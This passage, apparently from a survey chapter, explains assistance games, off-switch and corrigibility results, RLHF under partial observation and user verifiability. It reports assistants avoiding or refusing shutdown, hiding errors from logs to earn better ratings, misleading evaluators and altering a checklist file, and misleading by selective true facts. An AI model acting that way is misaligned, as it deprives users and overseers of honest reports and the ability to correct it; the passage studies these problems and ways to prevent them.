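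The third remedy is to show her something that would change her behaviour under only one of the two explanations. The assistant can say, "Café left, library right." She keeps going if her map is correct and turns round if it is reversed. Either way she ends up where she wanted to go, and the assistant learns which map she had without first knowing her goal.

This seems the best choice for the visitor, but it requires the assistant to suspect the right error. An announcement about left and right won't reveal that she has the wrong opening hours. She may also miss the announcement. If she misses one in five, her continuing left raises the probability that she wants the café to only 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 · 0.2), or 92%.

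### When the user model is wrong

Suppose the assistant doesn't consider reversed maps. It assumes that the visitor knows the way but turns in the wrong direction by accident on 30% of her walks. After one walk to the left, it too gives the café a 70% probability. But it treats each further walk as new evidence, and after five walks to the left it is 98.6% sure that she wants the café. If her map is reversed, the assistant becomes more certain of the wrong goal with each walk.

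An assistant that started out thinking accidents and a fixed map equally likely would do much better, putting the café at 74%. Someone who makes random mistakes would probably have gone right at least once in five walks, so her consistency points to a fixed map.

*Human irrationality* (2021) shows the same danger in simulations that compare inference using the correct model of a person's irrationality with inference that treats everyone as Boltzmann-rational. Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one case, a short-sighted person takes a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further off. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, her choice implies that the distant reward can't be worth much more to her.

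An assistant can also be wrong about which options the user had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that in the most extreme case, the assistant moves strongly towards the opposite of the user's true preferences. It also finds that some such errors do less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure could lean towards the less harmful errors.

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that one can construct tiny biases in a user's behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the user model, so improving the user model helps. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives how far behaviour can depart from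 each of the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong. The visitor's reversed map is a large departure, and a slightly better estimate of how often she slips up would not fix it.

### How much the assistant needs to see

When the goal is known and the designer has the right kind of model, a little data can be enough to learn how a user remembers or perceives. *More Than Irrational* describes an assistant that tracks a forgetful user, who sees an object in one room and must then go to the matching arm of a maze. The assistant holds many guesses about how fast her memory fades and, for each, many guesses about what she now remembers. After every move, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move. It recovered the true memory limit from fewer than 100 steps, but this user was also simulated, and the assistant already knew the maze and the form her forgetting took.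 Reddy and colleagues' model of how each pilot perceives tilt also needed only a few short flights, again with known goals. Neither result shows that an assistant can learn a user's goals and false beliefs together from so little data.

Language models might need less data about each user because they have learned a lot about people in general, but the evidence so far is mixed. *MindPower* (2025) tested whether models that take in images and text could correct people's false beliefs and complete their unstated goals. The models did worse than humans, and reasoned well only when someone had put the beliefs and goals into words.

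An assistant that knows what someone believes may also fail to act well on it. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) gave models the correct beliefs of the people in a task. A model with 27 billion parameters then completed 30 of 40 tasks, up from 22, but one with 4 billion completed only 8, up from 5. A version of Claude went from 38 to 37, which could be chance. On simpler questions about which source to consult, the smallest model chose correctly 145 times, and in all 145 cases it had some of the beliefs wrong. A choice may depend on only one belief, so an assistant can often choose well despite being wrong about some of the user's beliefs, if it is right about the relevant one.

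An assistant can't make up for missing observations by reasoning better. In *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) use a standard result from information theory to show that an assistant's actions can't reflect more about a user's situation than its record of her contains. However capable the assistant is, it can't get past 70% just by watching the visitor go left. It needs something else from her, such as an answer or a look at her map. They point out that the user often decides whether to provide this information, and that she may share less after the assistant has let her down.

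## Who should decide when user and assistant know different things

When an assistant can't find out what the user knows, it can still let her use that knowledge by leaving the decision to her. But if the assistant also knows something she doesn't, her decision won't take that into account.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the simplest version of this choice. A robot is considering one action, which will be worth U to the user. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off. She knows U, but the robot doesn't.

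A rational user allows the action only when U is positive, so the expected value of waiting is E[max(U, 0)]. This is at least as high as the expected value of acting at once, E[U], or of switching off, 0. The robot's expected value therefore never falls by waiting, and it rises if U could be either positive or negative given what the robot knows. This is the same argument as before about the value of free information, with the user's answer as the signal.

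Suppose an assistant is 80% sure that its user wants a folder deleted. Deleting it is worth 5 if she does and −10 if she doesn't, and keeping it is worth 0. Deleting without asking is worth 0.8 · 5 − 0.2 · 10 = 2 on average, while asking first is worth 0.8 · 5 = 4 if she always answers correctly. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 4 − 6e, which is still better when e is below one third. An assistant that is 95% sure should ask only if she is wrong less than about one time in ten. An assistant that is certain gains nothing by asking and does worse if she answers wrongly.

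Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. They also warn designers to represent the assistant's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident assistant will be hard to correct and an underconfident one won't be much use.

### When each party knows something

In that game, the user knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, where the user and the assistant each receive an observation that the other doesn't see.

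In the main example, a user wants to delete some files, and the assistant has code that might do it. The code works on only one of two versions of her operating system. She knows which version she has, and the assistant knows which version the code works on. The four combinations of her version and the code's version are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
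|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 refuses because the code is worth −1 to her on average, and a user with version 2.0 agrees because it is worth 2. The user and assistant together earn (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If the assistant never asks, they earn at most 1/2.

The best plan is to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. This earns (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. It beats always asking because the user's answers are right for modern code and wrong for legacy code. With legacy code, she refuses on version 1.0, where it would work, and agrees on version 2.0, where it won't. She makes these mistakes even though she is rational, because she can't see which type of code it is.

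If the assistant could add "this is legacy code" to its question, she would decide correctly every time and they would earn 2. They would also earn 2 if she told the assistant her version and let it decide.

### When one party can decide alone

Garber and colleagues prove a general rule behind these two solutions. If the user already knows everything relevant that the assistant has observed, the assistant can always leave the decision to her without lowering the payoff. If the assistant knows everything relevant that she has observed, it never needs to ask. The better-informed party can work out what the other would have contributed and produce the same result alone.

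The rule holds even if neither the user nor the assistant sees the whole situation. For example, when both are unsure whether the files have a backup, asking the user won't help if she knows no more than the assistant.

The user's observations include her own preferences, so an assistant that knows more than she does about computers may still lack something she knows. The rule therefore supports leaving decisions to a well-informed user much more strongly than it supports letting an expert assistant decide alone. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should, but the proof also requires the agent to know the user's observations. The file-deletion assistant doesn't know them, because it can't see her version.

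### Better information can mean fewer questions

Garber and colleagues show that the assistant may ask the user less often as she learns more, even though it can always defer to a user who knows everything it knows. A second version of the example has three system versions and two types of code, and all six combinations are equally likely.

| User's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
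| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that she can see only whether her version starts with 1 or 2. She agrees if it starts with 2 and refuses if it starts with 1, because the four possible results in that case average −3/4. The assistant does best by asking about both types of code, and they earn (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Now suppose she can see the full version number. On version 1.1, she agrees because the code is worth 1/2 on average, with a gain of 3 if it is B and a loss of 2 if it is A. On version 1.0, she still refuses, although code A would have been worth 1. If the assistant keeps asking about both types, they earn 7/6.

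The assistant can do better by running code A without asking. Across the three versions, the payoffs then add up to 1 − 2 + 3 = 2, compared with −2 + 3 = 1 if she decides. It still asks about code B, and they earn 8/6 = 4/3. The extra information raises their payoff by a third, and the assistant asks half as often.

Giving the assistant less information can also make it ask less. In another example, an assistant that can tell whether a program has few, some or many bugs should ask before fixing them unless there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it should ask only when there are few. The average payoff then falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

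Limited messages can have a similar effect. Garber and colleagues describe a game in which the assistant can make three different observations. With no way to send a message, it should always ask. If it can attach one of two messages, it does best to use them to distinguish two of the observations when it asks, and to act alone after the third. The third can be as common as one likes, so a single extra message can take the assistant from always asking to almost never asking. With three messages, it can report everything it sees, and always asking is optimal again. (With the payoffs printed in the paper, always asking is just as good when there are two messages, but a slight increase in one payoff breaks the tie.)

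Messages from the user can instead make the assistant ask more often. In one game, letting her send a single yes-or-no message makes the assistant ask in 40% of cases instead of 20%.

As in other games with a shared reward, giving the pair more information or more messages never lowers the best payoff they can achieve. Garber and colleagues do not determine how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

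### What the user can infer from a question

If the user knows under what conditions the assistant asks a question, she can learn something from being asked. In the first file-deletion game, a question means that the code is modern. She would have given the same answers without this inference, but in other cases the inference changes what she should do.

Suppose a user wants to send a report to a client who can open only one of two formats, old or new. She knows which format the client needs, and the assistant knows which format the report is in. Converting the report is worth 2 if it is in the wrong format and −1 if it is already in the right one. The payoffs come from an example in the appendix to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*.

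If the assistant always asks, converting is worth 1/2 on average whichever format the client needs, so the user always agrees and they earn 1/2. If it instead converts old-format reports without asking and asks only about new-format ones, she knows when it asks that the report is in the new format, and she agrees only if the client needs the old one. They now earn (−1 + 2 + 2)/4 = 3/4. An assistant that always asks can't convey the report's format this way.

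This message is only part of why the assistant asks less. Garber and colleagues also consider a naive user, who infers nothing from the question. In the example with three versions, the assistant still does best to ask her less often once she can see the full number.

The more basic reason is that she has to give the same answer in all the cases she can't tell apart. When she could see only the first digit, the pair couldn't run code B on version 1.1 without also running it on 1.0, where it costs 5. Now that she can see the full number, they can run it on 1.1 and not on 1.0. New information lets them act in combinations of cases they couldn't single out before, and the best combination may require more or fewer questions.

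### Does a higher payoff justify asking less?

The assistant in the first game raises the average payoff from 1 to 7/4 by not asking about legacy code. The calculation assumes that the assistant is right about the code and wants what the user wants, so the result should not be taken as advice for real assistants.

Suppose the assistant unknowingly mistakes one type of code for the other with probability e. Asking only about what it takes to be modern code then earns 7/4 − 2e, which is better than always asking if e is below 37.5%. Now suppose that running modern code on version 1.0 loses 50 instead of 5, because it destroys files she needs. If the assistant makes no mistakes, both plans earn the same as before, since neither ever runs modern code on version 1.0. But always asking is now better once e exceeds about 6%. The model's comparison of the two plans therefore doesn't reflect how much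 damage a misjudgement could do.

The assistant may also be wrong about what counts as damage. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an assistant choosing between a safe action worth 1 to the user and a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The user knows which value the risky action has. One time in ten, a programming error makes the assistant count the −50 as +54, and it doesn't know such an error is possible. It then takes the risky action even if she tells it to stop. She loses 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than she can gain from all the other cases combined.

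If the designers instead hard-code the assistant to stop whenever she tells it to, she can order the safe action and stop the assistant if it starts the risky one. Her average payoff is then 0.9. Carey argues for rules of this kind because they depend on one small, checked part of the system rather than on all its beliefs about what she wants. The protection fails if the assistant can find a way to act without giving her a chance to stop it.

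Garber and colleagues accept that the best policy in their model may not be desirable, because the payoff may leave out some of what the user cares about. They say it is still useful to know when an assistant has an incentive to avoid shutdown, whether or not shutdown would be good. The 7/4 is best read the same way. A designer who trains an assistant to maximise the payoff should expect it to stop asking in some cases, even if she would prefer it to ask.

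A designer can put deference first. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the assistant separate goals and ranks deference above its task, which guarantees deference in an adapted version of the partially observable game. In the file-deletion game, always asking would lower the average payoff by 3/4. That loss seems reasonable when a mistake could destroy the user's files, but not for every small decision. If the assistant can also say which type of code it has, always asking gives a payoff of 2 and nothing is lost.

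### What depends on each assumption

Garber and colleagues assume that the user and the assistant share the same payoff, that answers take no time or effort, that there is only one decision to make, and that the user is rational. They expect these assumptions to fail sometimes in practice.

When the user and assistant don't share a payoff, better information can make the user worse off, and an assistant that knows everything she knows may still decide against her. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the original off-switch result applies only to an assistant that is already trying to serve the user's interests, and that building one is a difficult open problem. Even an assistant that is uncertain about her wishes may not defer to her. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that it might not value learning, or might not be certain that deferring would reveal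 her actual preferences.

The claim that an assistant can always defer to a better-informed user relies on the assumption that answering questions takes no effort. In the folder example, asking gains 2 units when the assistant is 80% sure and 0.5 when it is 95% sure. If answering takes the user 1 unit of effort, only the less certain assistant should ask. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up each mug, which would make it practically useless. The case for acting alone on legacy code still holds without this assumption, because counting the user's effort only makes asking less worthwhile.

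When there is more than one decision to make, an assistant may refuse to switch off even though the user is rational and shares its payoff. Freedman and Gleave consider a game of 100 rounds in which one action is worth −1 and another is worth 1. The assistant proposes the bad action, and the user tells it to switch off. It would obey in a one-round game, but with 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on and propose something else. They find that giving the user a third answer, "wait", solves this problem. She can then reject a proposal without switching the assistant off, so it has no reason to ignore her if she does tell it to switch off.

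A rational user has to judge correctly from what she sees and draw the right conclusion from the assistant's decision to ask. If she makes mistakes, even the original game no longer guarantees deference. Freedman and Gleave expect more mistakes when she has to judge long plans. Asking her about one small step at a time would help, but she would have to answer many more questions. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when a user isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences can always do better than one that follows her literal orders. They also find that the robot performs worse if it has the wrong model of what she cares about or how rational she is, and they suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience.

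A naive user may judge well from her own observations but miss what the assistant's question implies. The plan that earns 7/4 still works for her, but in the report example she agrees every time, so they earn only 1/2. She can also lose by learning more. In one example from Garber and colleagues, she at first can't tell two kinds of case apart. One is worth 1, and the other is worth 2 or −3 depending on something only the assistant sees. Together they average 1/4, so she agrees, and the assistant asks only when the second kind would be worth 2. Once she can tell them apart, she refuses the second kind because it averages −1/2, and the shared payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A sophisticated user would infer from the question that this case is worth 2. The assistant has to tell a naive user this when it asks.

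## Training assistants on the judgments of people who see only part

The assistants in the off-switch games work from a known table of payoffs. Developers of real assistants have no such table, because nobody can write down everything a user cares about, so they often train the assistant on people's judgments of its work. If those people see only part of the work, the training rewards the assistant for what they believe happened.

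### Learning a reward from comparisons

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. A simple version has three steps:

1. An evaluator looks at two attempts at a task and picks the better one. She does this for many pairs.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a program that gives each attempt a score and predicts her choices from the scores.
3. They train the assistant to earn high scores.

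The method assumes she is a Boltzmann-rational user, so how often she prefers one attempt to another shows how much more it is worth to her. The *return* of attempt s, written G(s), is its total reward over all steps. With β = 1, an attempt she prefers 73% of the time must have a return 1 higher than the other's. Given enough comparisons, developers can work out every return this way, apart from a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

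That result requires her to see everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when she doesn't. It gives the example of ChatGPT users, who rate answers with a thumbs up or down without seeing the web pages the system has read. The same problem had already appeared in a 2017 experiment with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they approved of the wrong behaviour.

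### What her approval measures

Let s now stand for everything that happened in an attempt, and O(s) for the part she sees. She forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)) about what happened and judges the attempt by the return she expects. Standard RLHF treats this as a judgment of s itself, so it learns the return

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′), summed over everything that might have happened.

The trained assistant maximises the average of G_obs, written J_obs, which measures how good its work looks. The average of G, written J, measures how good the work is. Lang and colleagues split the difference into two errors:

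overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

They then define two failures by comparing the trained assistant with the one that would be best for her. In *deceptive inflation*, she overestimates the trained assistant's work by more on average, and the work looks better to her. In *overjustification*, she underestimates its work by less on average, but the work is worse. A doctoral student overjustifies if he spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he worked, when 15 minutes would have left time to plan the next steps.

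Suppose that what happened fully determines what she sees, and that training produces an assistant that looks best to her but isn't best. Lang and colleagues prove that this assistant must show at least one of the two failures, provided the best assistant doesn't look equally good. J_obs − J equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The trained assistant looks better than the best one (higher J_obs) but does worse (lower J), so this difference is larger for it. She must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

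Neither definition requires the assistant to intend anything. The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation, a common alternative that trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Hiding a failure, and working to avoid suspicion

In the main example of Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs a graphics driver, for a reward of 1, and may then try to install CUDA. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 5. The evaluator sees only a log file. The assistant can keep error messages out of the log, but hiding a failure this way subtracts another 1 because the evaluator would want to know about it. Successes appear in the log either way.

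If a log mentions only the driver, the assistant may therefore have stopped there (a return of 1) or tried CUDA and hidden a failure (a return of −5). The table gives average returns for two versions of the task. "Suspicion" is the probability she assigns to a hidden failure when she sees the short log.

| After installing the driver, the assistant | Real return (success 50%, suspicion 50%) | How it looks | Real return (success 10%, suspicion 90%) | How it looks |
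|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Suppose an attempt to install CUDA succeeds half the time, and the assistant should try it and log any error. The person judging the work sees only the log. She scores a logged failure at −4 but a hidden one at −2, because without an error message she thinks the assistant may have stopped rather than failed. Training on her scores therefore favours hiding errors. This is an example of deceptive inflation, since she overrates each hidden failure by 3 points, or 1.5 on average across all attempts, and the work looks better to her than it would if the assistant logged its errors.

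She could prevent this by being more suspicious, since hiding stops looking better once her suspicion passes 5/6, or about 83%. An assistant trained to hide errors never stops after the driver, so a short log from it always means a failure. If she learned this, she would rate the short log at −5, and hiding would no longer help. But in the model, her belief stays fixed during training. Lang and colleagues note that if she knew the assistant's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, her ratings would be right on average whatever she saw, but they consider this unrealistic.

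Suspicion causes a different problem, called overjustification, when CUDA rarely installs. The assistant should then stop after installing the driver, but the person judging it is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure, so she estimates the return from stopping at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA without hiding errors usually fails, but she estimates the return from that at −2.5. Training therefore favours the attempt, even though it lowers her real return by 3.5 and serves mainly to show that the assistant isn't hiding anything.

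In this version, no level of suspicion would lead training to favor stopping. A hidden attempt that fails leaves the same short log as stopping, and one that works leaves a visible success, so a hidden attempt never looks worse than stopping and sometimes looks better.

Lang and colleagues also describe a task in which an empty log can mean success. The assistant has installed Python and may try to add NumPy, a library for numerical work. The installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 5 and a failure −1. The normal log records only errors, so the person judging the assistant can't tell a success from no attempt. A detailed log would show a success, but she dislikes seeing the extra detail, so a success is then worth only 4. Not counting the Python installation, trying with the normal log is worth 2 on average, trying with the detailed log 1.5, and not trying 0.

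If she thinks silence means success only 10% of the time, the detailed log looks best to her and the assistant overjustifies. If she thinks silence means success 90% of the time, not trying at all looks worth 4.5 to her, and training favours an assistant that does nothing and gets credit for success. This assistant also meets the formal definition of overjustification, even though it justifies nothing, because she slightly underrates silent successes and it never produces any.

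### Systems trained on mistaken approval

Experiments have produced similar behaviour in trained systems. In a 2024 study by Cloud and colleagues, a simulated overseer couldn't tell whether the system had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad, and the system learned to go to the ghost. Denison and colleagues (2024) reported that a language model convinced a simulated evaluator that a checklist was complete by altering a file without the evaluator's knowledge.

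Human evaluators can be misled too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had people with limited time or expertise judge computer programs and answers to questions. The models led them to think the work was better than it was. Emmons and colleagues cite this study and *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) as experimental evidence that optimising for human feedback teaches language models to mislead people.

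OpenAI's 2024 report on its o1 model also found that the model sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out something important. This finding is weaker evidence about training, since a model could do this for reasons other than an evaluator seeing only part of the situation.

These results, all from 2024 or earlier, establish that trained systems can make their work look better than it is, but they can't show how often current assistants do this.

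The CUDA example suggests why better assistants might still hide errors. When suspicion is 50%, hiding errors makes the work look better by 2(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This gain falls from 1 for an assistant that succeeds half the time to 0.1 for one that succeeds 95% of the time, but it reaches zero only if the assistant never fails. A more capable assistant may also do more work that its evaluator can't follow.

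### An assistant that turns the log back on

An assistance game can lead to the opposite behaviour. Emmons and colleagues describe an assistant that installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off. The assistant can turn logging on first or leave it off. The installation succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment. Running it is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't, and not running it is worth 0.

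Without a log, running the experiment would be worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only after a success, which gives her 0.5 on average. The assistant's best policy is to turn logging on, even though half the time the log will reveal that it failed.

The log is valuable here because it improves her next decision. In the RLHF examples, the evaluator only decides which attempt she prefers, so a log entry can affect only the assistant's score. Emmons and colleagues point out that RLHF can be described as an assistance game in which her only action is to choose between two attempts, and the assistant then acts on an estimate of her reward. On this description, RLHF has the same goal as the assistance game and goes wrong because its estimate of her reward is wrong.

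The two examples also differ in what the person believes. The user in the logging example knows that half of all installations fail, while the evaluator can be wrong about what a short log means. To separate the effect of the objective from that of beliefs, suppose the user is 90% sure CUDA has installed whenever there is no log. If there is no log, she then runs the experiment and expects it to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 · 2 = 0.7.

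| | What she expects before the experiment | What she gets on average |
|---|---|---|
| Logging off | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Logging on | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An assistant trained on ratings she gives before the experiment will leave logging off, while one that maximises her real reward will turn it on. She is equally mistaken in both cases, so the difference comes from the objective. Training on ratings she gives after the experiment would also favour logging, because by then she has seen whether CUDA works.

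The comparison assumes that the assistant knows what the experiment is worth to her, but in an assistance game it has to learn that from what she does. If it learns from her early ratings and treats 0.7 as the real value of a silent installation, it will make the same mistake as RLHF. The assistance game sets the right goal, but developers still have to find out what she values from her, even though she sees only part of what happens.

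An assistant with the right goal may sometimes hide information too, like the one that removed incompatible versions from a list. But it has no reason to hide a failure just to improve its score.

### Reading the ratings in light of her beliefs

If developers knew how the evaluator forms her beliefs, they could correct for them. In the NumPy task, suppose she sees a 10% chance that a silent log means success, and rates the silent log 0.5 higher than no attempt. A silent success is then worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 to her. If she instead sees a 90% chance, she rates the silent log 4.5 higher, and 4.5 / 0.9 is again 5. This calculation works because developers can infer the value of not trying from her other ratings.

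Lang and colleagues tested this correction on a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. They fitted reward models to its choices with and without the correction, then computed the best policy for each model. "Loss" is the average real return lost by following the learned policy.

| Task and evaluator | Best plan | Standard RLHF | Loss | With her beliefs included | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
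| CUDA succeeds 50%, suspicion 50% | Try, log errors | Try, hide errors | 0.5 | Try, hide errors | 0.5 |
| CUDA succeeds 10%, suspicion 90% | Stop | Try, log errors | 3.5 | Stop | 0 |
| NumPy, silence means success 90% | Try, normal log | Don't try | 2 | Try, normal log | 0 |
| NumPy, silence means success 10% | Try, normal log | Try, detailed log | 0.5 | Try, normal log | 0 |

The correction fails in the first row because her ratings give only an average of the two returns. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so she can't rate the two cases separately. Suppose both cases are really worth 11 and she thinks they are equally likely. A reward model that gives 111 to the hidden setting and −89 to the open one fits her choices perfectly, because the average is still 11, but an assistant trained on that model would hide its errors.

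In general, let G′ be a change to the returns that could come from some reward function. Her feedback can't rule it out if

Σ B(s | o) G′(s) = 0 for every observation o that she might receive.

Lang and colleagues call the set of all such changes the *ambiguity*. More ratings of the same kind won't reduce it. If the ambiguity contains only zero, as in the NumPy task, her choices determine the return up to a constant. If it contains more, training may still produce good behaviour by luck, which is how they explain the second row of the table. They also construct a case in which some returns that fit her feedback lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF does.

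Real developers would know her beliefs only approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that, without ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. But a small error can still change which plan looks best. If she takes silence as success 10% of the time and developers assume 20%, they will value a silent success at 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 instead of 5. The detailed log then looks like the better plan, and the assistant overjustifies again. In this task, that happens whenever developers assume more than 12.5%.

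### Modelling beliefs about a few features

An evaluator who reads a log of several thousand lines doesn't give a probability to every possible course of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that she thinks in terms of a few features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw. If wᵢ is how much she values feature i, then

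real return: G(s) = Σ λᵢ(s) wᵢ

her rating: G_O(o) = Σ εᵢ(o) wᵢ,

where λᵢ(s) is how much of the feature is really there, and εᵢ(o) is how much of it she believes is there. Developers who know both λ and ε can use her ratings to find the values wᵢ, and then apply them to what really happened.

In one example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code. One has a security flaw that she misses, and she sees no flaw in the others. Her ratings contain no information about how much she dislikes flaws, so a reward model that favours flaws would fit her feedback as well as one that penalises them.

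Adding a fifth piece of code whose flaw she does notice solves the problem. Suppose she rates it −8 and rates the piece with the missed flaw 2, believing that both are valid and are alike apart from the flaw she noticed. A flaw must then lower her rating by 10, so developers can correct the 2 to −8 even though she missed the flaw in that piece. Standard RLHF would have treated the 2 as approval of flawed code.

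Lang and Forré prove that her feedback determines the return if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations she has believed she was seeing. Her beliefs about each piece of code don't have to be correct, as long as together they are varied enough to meet this condition. Prior knowledge can make up for missing ratings. In another example, a child's ratings of four stories are enough to work out how much she likes each of four features, such as scariness and moral lessons. Three are enough if developers already know that her liking for scariness is the exact opposite of her liking for moral lessons.

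The correction for the missed flaw works only if someone knows that the flaw is there and that the evaluator missed it. The developers or another AI system must therefore see what happened in the evaluator's place.

Developers also don't know all the features an evaluator has in mind. Lang and Forré show that developers don't need the exact list if their model is broad enough to represent every combination of returns and ratings that the true model allows. If this broader model leaves no ambiguity about the return, the return it gives is correct. But a broader model can fit the same feedback in more ways, so it may leave more ambiguity than the true model, and one with too many features may need far more ratings. A model with too few features may be unable to represent what the evaluator values.

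Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models. Researchers have found that simple linear maps can translate some of those representations into concepts that people understand. Lang and Forré's theory needs a similar translation into the evaluator's features, which would also have to capture her mistakes, including flaws she fails to notice. The paper is purely theoretical and leaves testing to later work.

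### Giving evaluators a fuller view

Developers could instead try to improve what the evaluator sees. Lang and colleagues mention letting her ask the assistant what happened, which would bring her closer to a full view. This requires a reliable way to extract the information the assistant has, and they describe that as an unsolved problem.

They also mention combining cheap ratings based on a partial view with expensive ones based on the full record. The CUDA example illustrates how many full checks this might take. Suppose she sees the full record in a share f of cases, and the reward model learns the average of her ratings. With suspicion at 50%, a hidden failure then scores −2(1 − f) − 5f, or −2 − 3f. This is lower than the −4 for a logged failure only if f is more than two thirds.

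Fewer checks would be enough if developers subtracted an extra penalty whenever a check revealed a hidden failure. With a penalty of 20, for example, checking about 9% of cases would be enough. The penalty would have to apply only to hidden failures. If it also applied to failures the assistant had logged, it would penalize honest reports and strengthen the incentive to hide failures.

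## What the user can check for herself

Developers can pay for full checks on a sample of an assistant's work, but a user who has asked one question usually has to judge the answer alone, with whatever evidence she has. *Verifiability* is how well she can do this. It depends on whether she can confirm what the assistant shows her and notice what it has left out.

If an assistant tells the user that a flat has no damp when it does, she can find out by touching the walls. If it describes the kitchen and never mentions damp, she has no statement to test. She will discover the problem only if she already has damp in mind, in which case she can also ask "Is there any damp?" The assistant must then answer, decline or admit that it doesn't know.

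### Facts, summaries and recommendations

An assistant that has read forty details about a flat could show the user a few of them unchanged, write a summary, or just tell her to take the flat.

| What she gets | Can it state something false? | Can it omit something important? | What she can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected original facts | Only if the record is wrong | Yes | Each fact |
| A generated summary | Yes | Yes | Each claim, if she can find its source |
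| A bare recommendation | It states no facts, but the advice may be bad | It omits all the reasons | Little until she has acted on it |

Guo and Spiess prefer to show the user the original facts. They call a value copied unchanged from the record "correct by construction", even if an unreliable language model chose which values to show. A generated summary has no such guarantee, since the model might write "recently rewired" about a flat whose record never mentions wiring. Facts also let the user apply what only she knows. If she works nights, "bedroom faces the street" may be enough for her to decide, while "take it" gives her nothing to combine with that knowledge.

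The guarantee holds only if ordinary software copies the facts. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined the components of several AI research agents, which search for documents and write reports on them. Components that extracted passages still made mistakes in 3.8% and 6.4% of the calls sampled. Components that summarised one document at a time had a mistake rate of 0.9% in one agent and 14.9% in another that used a weaker model. A component that summarised all the documents from a search together had a rate of 62.0%. The researchers sampled extracts and summaries differently, so those rates aren't directly comparable, but combining many sources was clearly riskier than summarising one.

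Even accurate facts can leave a false impression. Suppose one flat in five has damp, but only one in ten freshly painted flats does, because owners who paint also tend to make repairs. An assistant describing a flat that is both freshly painted and damp mentions only the paint. A naive reader lowers her estimate of the chance of damp from 20% to 10%. However carefully she inspects the paint, she will find that the assistant told the truth.

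Guo and Spiess acknowledge in a footnote that an assistant with other aims could mislead a user this way. An honest assistant could do the same by accident if its record had no entry for damp. Their argument therefore shows that selected facts protect her against false statements, but she is still as exposed to omissions as she would be with a summary. This protection is still useful because she can look for what might be missing instead of checking every line. A link to all forty details would also help her look for omissions, provided she can read them.

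### Describing images to people who cannot see them

Blind and low-vision people increasingly photograph something and ask an AI system what the photograph shows. The photograph is the full record, but the user can't inspect it. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a paper on blind and low-vision people who make 3D models, notes that they can't independently confirm whether an AI description is accurate, and that some treat these systems as more authoritative than they are.

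What users want to know varies with the situation. In *Querying Multimodal Scientific Papers with AI* (2026), one blind scientist wanted to hear what a figure meant before hearing what it looked like. Another learned that black lines marked the subduction zones on a map, but this was useless to him without the zones' locations. Some descriptions of figures with several panels covered only a few of the panels. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) found that scene descriptions made users less worried about getting around, but that users wanted different amounts of detail.

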